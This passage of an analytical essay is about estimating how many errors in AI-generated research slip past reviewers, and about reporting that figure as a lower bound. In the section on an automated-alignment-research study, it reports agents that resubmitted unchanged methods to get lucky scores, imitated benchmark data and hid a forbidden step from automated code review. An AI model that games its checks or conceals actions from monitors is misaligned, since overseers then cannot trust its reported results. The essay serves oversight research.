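Suppose a team draws 300 approved outputs at random after substitution and obtains ground truth for each. It should expect about 20 to be wrong, which gives an estimate of 6.7% with a 95% interval from about 4.4% to 10.1%. The interval puts both an upper and a lower limit on the residual error rate, and it contains the true 6.6%. It excludes the second grader's 0.9% and, narrowly, the stronger auditor's 4.0%. If the team checked 3,000 outputs from several batches and found 200 errors, the interval would narrow to 5.8% to 7.6%. More data now brings the estimate closer to the truth, so the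 residual error rate is identified.

The interval covers only chance variation in the sample. The ground truth can also be wrong, as it was when FrontierMath's grader rejected correct answers. If its verdicts were wrong for 2% of correct outputs and 2% of incorrect ones, the measured rate would average 8.3% instead of 6.6%.

Ground truth may also be unobtainable for some outputs. Dropping them from the sample gives the error rate of only the checkable outputs, which may be the easier ones. It is safer to calculate the rate twice, counting the uncheckable outputs first as all right and then as all wrong. If 240 of the 300 outputs can be checked and 20 of those are wrong, the error rate in the sample is between 20/300, or 6.7%, and 80/300, or 27%. This range is wide, but it is more useful than a narrower one that leaves out the difficult cases.

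Ground-truth checks usually take a lot of work, and a stronger auditor can make the estimate more precise without adding more of them. In the example after substitution, the auditor reads all 974 approved outputs and finds 38.7 errors, which leaves 25.5 among the other 935.5. Checking a random 300 of those against ground truth should reveal about 8 errors, which scales up to 25.5, and adding the auditor's 38.7 gives the correct total of 64.2. The typical sampling error is more than a third smaller than it would be with 300 ground-truth checks and no auditor. The team still has to confirm the errors the auditor reports.

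### Whether results carry over from tasks with answers

Ground truth is hardest to get on the tasks where people's judgement is least reliable. Bowkis and colleagues propose two substitutes. The first is work that an expert can judge reliably but a non-expert reviewer can't. The second is a research project that scientists finished after the date when the model's training data ends. A researcher can give an agent the notes and code from the middle of the project, let it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the project's.

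Both would let an estimator count the errors that reviewers miss instead of inferring them. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to catch them. This would produce a catalogue of the errors that each kind of review misses.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to tasks without answers. The model and the reviewers may be the same, and a reviewer who accepts a confident but unsupported argument in one field may well do so in another. But developers can train on ground truth where answers exist and have to rely on approval where they don't, so the model's errors on tasks with answers may be fewer and easier to find. Finished projects are also a selected group, because they exclude questions that nobody managed to settle. And the experts who supply the ground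 truth have blind spots, which matter more in a field where nothing is settled.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training. A developer might train a model to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will also learn to design good ones. But if nobody can judge the designs, the developer can't measure whether the skill has carried over. They see two possible solutions, a theory of generalisation good enough to predict what carries over and a better way to evaluate the designs.

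A team can partly check this using tasks with known answers. It can measure its reviewers' recall in one field, use it to predict the number of missed errors in another, and compare the prediction with ground truth. If the prediction fails, there is little reason to trust the method in a third field without known answers. A success would be weaker evidence, because the third field may differ more from the first than the second did.

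*Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes an experiment with the same asymmetry, which gives safety researchers faulty AI work without telling them and tests whether they notice. Researchers who miss simple flaws can't be expected to find complicated ones, but finding the simple ones would be little evidence that they could find the complicated ones. The paper's author now thinks the experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form.

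### Debate, and evidence that is not independent

Another way to strengthen an auditor is scalable oversight, which means helping people make judgements that are too hard for them alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the person may only have to judge that step. Other proposals break a hard question into easier ones and build the answer from the parts.

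Debate can make an error detectable when it lies in one step that a person would recognise as wrong once it was pointed out. Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on debate for safety research. The first is that some of the smaller questions it breaks a problem into will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a real one. They accept that debate helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

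Their second objection is that debate suits deductive arguments, in which the conclusion follows if every step holds. An assessment of whether a model is scheming instead combines many uncertain findings and has to allow for what they have in common. For illustration, suppose the odds of scheming start at even, and each of ten papers would halve them on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. If all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave and count as one piece of evidence, the odds fall only to 1 to 2, or 33%. Debaters examining any one of the papers might find nothing wrong with it.

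The residual error rate of the papers doesn't include this kind of mistake, because it counts errors in each output separately. All ten papers could be correct and the assessment built on them could still be badly wrong. Checking the papers in pairs may also miss the problem, since Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can depend on one another even when every pair is independent.

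They suggest mapping such dependencies, as engineers do in the safety arguments for complex systems. They also suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has shown. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and better predictions would earn a higher score. People would then have fewer papers to check and combine. But an error that runs through the original research would carry over into the new studies, because the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions.

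### Two views of human judgement

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more hopeful about people's ability to evaluate AI research. He distinguishes research by how people judge it. They judge some research only by whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they judge whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is right, and he thinks humanity has a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, experiments and formal proofs don't help much, and he thinks the record is much weaker.

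Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles normal science, so he expects people to judge it fairly well. Automated researchers could do much of this work, including testing better ways to evaluate conceptual alignment research. He limits this argument to AI systems that aren't trying to deceive anyone, and considers deception separately. He also thinks it's an open question how far AI help can extend what human judges can evaluate, and doubts it would enable ordinary crowd workers to assess new work in string theory.

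He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that science has made progress, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. For Bowkis and colleagues, individual judgement has often been poor and later work has corrected it, which takes time that a developer about to deploy a model may not have. A good record over decades is evidence that errors eventually come to light, but it is much weaker evidence about the error rate in a batch that reviewers approved last week. FrontierMath fits both views. Mathematicians had vetted its problems in a field with strong methods of checking, and a closer review found the errors, but more than a year after Epoch AI started using the set.

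Carlsmith's distinction is a reason to report separate error estimates for different kinds of work. Expert re-grading can come close to the true number of errors in experimental code or a calculation. When the work is a conclusion about what an experiment implies, the experts may miss the same errors as the reviewers, so the errors they find give a much looser lower bound.

### When a benchmark takes the reviewer's place

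In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy. They cite the warning by Bowkis and colleagues and answer that flawed human judgement can't let errors pass in their set-up, because an objective benchmark decides whether a fix works instead of people.

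A benchmark that agents optimise against is itself a reviewer. It detects some failures and misses others, and the search keeps whatever scores well. It does have advantages over a person, since it doesn't tire and applies the same rules every time. But some of the benchmarks in this study relied on a language model to grade free-form answers, so the scores can still depend on a judge that misses some errors. The audits of SWE-bench show that even a benchmark of fixed tests can reward the wrong thing.

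As a precaution, the study had agents optimise scores on three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour, and held out another that they never saw. On the held-out benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds. Chen and colleagues report that the gains did not carry over when the agents optimised a single benchmark. This is what one would expect if each benchmark has blind spots that a search can exploit, and several benchmarks have fewer blind spots in common.

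Chen and colleagues also distinguished between checks that had influenced their choices and checks that hadn't. Once they had used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, they treated it as part of the selection. For the final test they used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through difficult multi-turn conversations, because no choice had depended on it. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost all the Petri tests. In a further experiment with two larger models, the agents optimised the Petri scores directly, so an estimate of the remaining misbehaviour in that experiment would need a different auditor.

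Selection can inflate a score even without any blind spots. The winning methods were the best of roughly 150 the agents tried, and Chen and colleagues note that the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Scoring the winner again on fresh test questions would remove that part of the bias, but it would not reveal failures that the benchmark doesn't measure.

The agents also tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 of their runs and excluded 2.4%. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated review of their code. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitoring detected. Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and reviewed their code before each run, so the agents and their reviewer may well have shared blind spots.

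## Reporting the estimate as a lower bound

A team that has estimated its residual error rate will write the result into a report, and many readers will see only that sentence. In the worked example after substitution, two reviewers read 1,000 outputs and capture–recapture gives a residual error rate of 0.4%. The true rate is 5.8%. (The figures are still invented expected counts.) A bad version of the sentence would be:

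> After checks by two independent reviewers, the error rate is 0.4%.

A good version keeps the number and limits it to what the reviewers could see:

> We estimate that at least 0.4% of the 966 outputs that reviewers A and B both approved contain errors they could have found. We planted errors in March 2026, after the developer had trained the model on both reviewers' verdicts, and each reviewer caught 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. We have no estimate for errors that neither reviewer can detect.

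In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) uses the term "incredible certitude" for giving an exact figure that depends on assumptions researchers can't support. Reporting the estimate of undetected errors as an exact figure is an example, because it depends on the unsupported assumption that undetected errors are like the detected ones.

### The details a reader needs

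The report should name each detector and give the model version, the prompt and the time spent per output. Alharbi's AI reviewers caught nearly twice as many planted errors with a more detailed prompt, so readers learn little from the description "an AI reviewer". The report should also state whether the developer trained the model on these detectors' verdicts or used the verdicts to choose between versions of it.

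The report should give recall separately for each type of error, including types with a recall of zero. It should also give the date the team last measured recall, so that readers can tell whether the model has changed since. Gulati and Wunder advise retesting a detector after any change to the model, the data or the way the model runs. When they fitted a detector on one set of mathematics problems and used it on another, it ranked errors less well in all six tests, though the settings for running the model had also changed.

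The phrase "errors these detectors could have found" limits the estimate in the same way as "observable population" in Johndrow and colleagues, who estimate only the individuals with a reasonable chance of appearing on a list. "At least" should stay next to the number in every table and summary, because people copy numbers without their footnotes. If the team adds a 95% interval, it should explain that the interval covers only chance variation. Otherwise readers will take its upper end as the highest possible error rate.

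Finally, the team should publish how many outputs both reviewers flagged (17.2 in the example), how many only A flagged and how many only B flagged (8.6 each), and how many neither flagged (965.6). Readers can then redo the estimate under their own assumptions.

### What each assumption buys

Manski calls a quantity partially identified when data and assumptions narrow the range of its logically possible values but leave more than one. He recommends starting with the data alone, then adding assumptions and reporting how far each one narrows the range.

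His simplest case is a survey in which some answers are missing. Without assumptions about the missing answers, the range for the share of people who would answer "yes" is as wide as the share of missing answers. In review, the missing data are the true verdicts on approved outputs. After substitution, the reviewers have found 34.4 errors and approved 965.6 outputs, so between 3.4% and 100% of all outputs are wrong. Before training the range was 16.4% to 100%, so the range widens when the model gets more outputs approved. The residual error rate covers only the approved outputs, for which every true verdict is missing, so its range is 0% to 100%.

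A worst-case upper limit of 100% doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the outputs. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later considered the results too large to be useful. The table shows what further assumptions would add in the example, where the true values are 90 errors and 5.8%.

| What the analyst assumes | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Residual error rate |
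|---|---|---|
| The errors found are real | 34 to 1,000 | 0% to 100% |
| Also, the reviewers work independently and find the same kinds of error easy | 39 to 1,000 | 0.4% to 100% |
| Also, each reviewer has at least a 50% chance of catching any detectable error, and at most 60% of errors are undetectable | 39 to 115 | 0.4% to 8.3% |
| The reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find | 39 | 0.4% |

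The upper bound of 115 assumes that each reviewer has at least a 50% chance of catching a detectable error and that at least 40% of all errors are detectable. The two reviewers together would then have at least a 75% chance of catching it, so the 34.4 errors found imply at most 45.8 detectable errors and at most 115 errors in total.

The strongest assumptions give a single number, but it is wrong. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. A report that includes the whole table lets readers choose the result that relies only on assumptions they believe.

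### An upper limit from recall measured elsewhere

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how much a panel of language models can reveal about the share of items with some property, such as being wrong. If the models' mistakes may be related in any way, the range is 0% to 100% however many models answer. Assuming that wrong items attract at least as many flags as correct ones doesn't narrow it. An outside measurement of recall does:

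share of items that are wrong ≤ share flagged / recall

Chen and colleagues demonstrate this on 1,000 texts, of which experts had judged 65% toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the texts and had caught 79.5% of the toxic ones, which gives an upper limit of 70.7% on the toxic share. To allow for chance in the recall figure, they replaced it with the lower end of its confidence range, 75.5%, which raised the limit to 74.4%. When they kept only the number of models that flagged each text, and not which models did, the range between their lower and upper limits became nearly twice as wide.

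The upper limit holds only if the recall figure still applies. In the worked example, the two reviewers together catch 82% of errors before training and 38% after substitution. Dividing the 34.4 errors found by the old 82% gives an upper limit of 42 errors, less than half of the actual 90. Chen and colleagues propose a test for calibration figures that no longer fit the data, but it wouldn't help here, because finding 34.4 errors is consistent with a recall of 82%.

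### A sensitivity table for undetectable errors

A team that hasn't measured recall on the current model's errors can still show how much the answer depends on what it doesn't know. Let h be the undetectable share of all errors. Capture–recapture estimates only the remaining share, 1 − h, so:

estimated errors in all = capture–recapture estimate / (1 − h)

After substitution, the capture–recapture estimate is 38.7.

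| Assumed h | Estimated errors in all | Errors both reviewers missed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.7 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 52 | 17 | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 43 | 4.4% |
| 0.75 | 155 | 120 | 12.5% |

In the example, 48 of the 90 errors are undetectable, so the true h is 0.53. Using that value gives an estimate of 83 errors, still 7 too few. Capture–recapture put the number of detectable errors at only 38.7, not 42, because some are easier to detect than others, and dividing by 0.47 turns that shortfall of 3.3 into 7. Each row is therefore a lower bound on the total number of errors for its value of h.

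Dulce Rubio and Kennedy's sensitivity analysis is a precedent for this kind of table, since it turns the estimate into a range that depends on the analyst's assumptions.

Here, h is the undetectable share of all errors, including the ones the reviewers caught. It's easy to enter 0.86 by mistake, which is the undetectable share of only the errors that both reviewers missed. That would give an estimate of about 280.

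The team can also start from a limit on the residual error rate and calculate the value h must stay below for the batch to pass. That value is about 0.12 for a limit of 1%, 0.34 for 2.5% and 0.53 for 5%. With the 1% limit, the team can then debate whether fewer than an eighth of the errors are undetectable, instead of debating the error rate.

### Where a value of h could come from

The value of h has to come from a source that can detect errors the reviewers can't. The reviewers' records would look the same however many of these errors there were, and asking the reviewers to guess only collects opinions about errors they can imagine.

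The best source for h is a set of tasks with known answers, done by the current model and judged by the same reviewers. If the reviewers together miss 62% of the wrong outputs, h is at most 0.62, because some of the missed errors may be detectable but hard to find. A team with this measurement doesn't strictly need h, because it can estimate the total number of errors by dividing the number the reviewers found by their measured recall, as it would with seeds made from the model's own wrong outputs.

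A stronger auditor can provide a lower bound. Suppose it finds 24 errors that the reviewers still miss when they look again. Adding those to the estimated 38.7 gives about 63 errors and an h of at least 0.38. The true value remains unknown because the auditor also misses some errors.

An earlier version of the model is a poor source for h. Before training, h was 0.1, and using that value after substitution gives an estimate of 43 errors. Published studies of other models can show that a high h is possible, but they rarely measure it. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, reviewers approved 47.9% of the wrong programs after training. That rate is an upper bound on h for those reviewers and programs, because a single reviewer also misses errors by chance.

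### What a lower bound can decide

A lower bound can justify rejecting a model. Before training, the stronger auditor in the worked example confirmed 49 errors among 862 approved outputs, or 5.7%. If the limit is 5%, the batch fails, and any undetected errors would only raise the rate. If the rate is estimated from a sample instead of counted, the lower end of its interval should also be above the limit.

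A lower bound that falls below the acceptance limit can't justify accepting the model, because the true rate may be higher. After substitution, the same auditor measured 4.0% when the true rate was 6.6%. Accepting the model requires an upper bound on the true rate, which can come from checking a random sample against ground truth or from a maximum value of h that the team can defend.

Manski argues that people can make a reasonable decision without settling on one hypothesis. One rule he recommends is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. Suppose that using a batch is worth 100 and each percentage point of residual error reduces that value by 20, so the batch is worth using below 5%. With a range of 0.4% to 8.3%, accepting could lose 66 and rejecting could forgo 91, so the better choice under this rule is to accept.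 If up to 75% of errors might be undetectable instead of 60%, the top of the range rises to 15.4%. Accepting could then lose 209, so the better choice is to reject. The decision changes even though the lower bound is 0.4% in both cases, so the lower bound alone can't determine it.

### Why lower bounds can rank models wrongly

Comparing two versions of a model by their lower bounds can rank them in the wrong order. In the worked example, substitution lowers the two-reviewer estimate from 0.7% to 0.4% while the true rate rises from 4.3% to 5.8%.

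If the estimates for two versions are "at least 0.7%" and "at least 0.4%", either version could be better. Comparing them would be sound if the same share of errors were undetectable in both, but training on approval changes that share. If h was 0.1 before training, the new version is worse if its h exceeds about 0.39. To show that one model is better, a team needs an upper bound for that model that is below the other's lower bound.

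Gulati and Wunder warn that the same gain in recall lowers the residual error rate more when the model makes more errors. They therefore recommend comparing detectors' reductions in that rate only on the same set of outputs.

### How two published reports word their figures

The results table in Kwon's study of AI code reviewers gives an error rate of 0.0% for the 178 claims. The same cell also lists 2.1%, with a note that this figure is for reference and isn't an upper limit. The next column also counts claims that the scoring model couldn't settle, which raises the rate to 0.6%.

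Kwon rewrote 12 true claims to be false, and the scorer rejected all of them. Kwon says this result is still consistent with the scorer missing about a quarter of such claims. The scorer could have rejected half of the 12 on their wording alone, so the test provides even less useful evidence. Kwon advises against using the error rate to decide what to delete or publish, because it doesn't identify the quantity needed for those decisions.

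This is unusually careful, but readers will still copy "error rate 0.0%". "The scorer found no false claims among 178, all about the same eight programs" would be safer. A sensitivity table wouldn't help, since zero divided by 1 − h is zero for every h.

Gulati and Wunder can call their figure an error rate because they check answers against known solutions. They limit their claims to the models, tasks and settings they tested, and disclose that they left out 1,682 of 63,876 answers, mostly ones that broke off or couldn't be scored. But they emphasise the improvement over a simpler detector, a reduction of 0.38 to 2.01 percentage points in the error rate among unreviewed answers. Applying their identity to their figures shows that between about 3% and 47% of those answers were still wrong. A reader deciding whether to release the answers needs this remaining error rate more than the improvement.

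### A checklist for judging another team's figure

1. Find out what the figure is a share of: approved outputs, all outputs, or only those the team could check.
2. Ask whether somebody confirmed the errors against evidence. If not, the figure may be too high or too low, and it isn't a lower bound.
3. List the detectors and ask whether their verdicts, or those of similar reviewers, influenced training or the choice of model. If nobody can say, assume they did.
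4. Check when the team last measured recall, on what errors, and whether the developer has trained the model since. Set aside any recall figure from before the latest training.
5. Look for recall by type of error, and for types on which it is zero.
6. Ask whether the team checked a random sample of approved outputs against ground truth. If it did, use that interval. If it didn't, read the figure as "at least".
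7. Calculate the value of h at which the decision would change, and ask the team for evidence from outside the review that the true value is lower. Without that evidence, don't accept the model on the strength of the figure.
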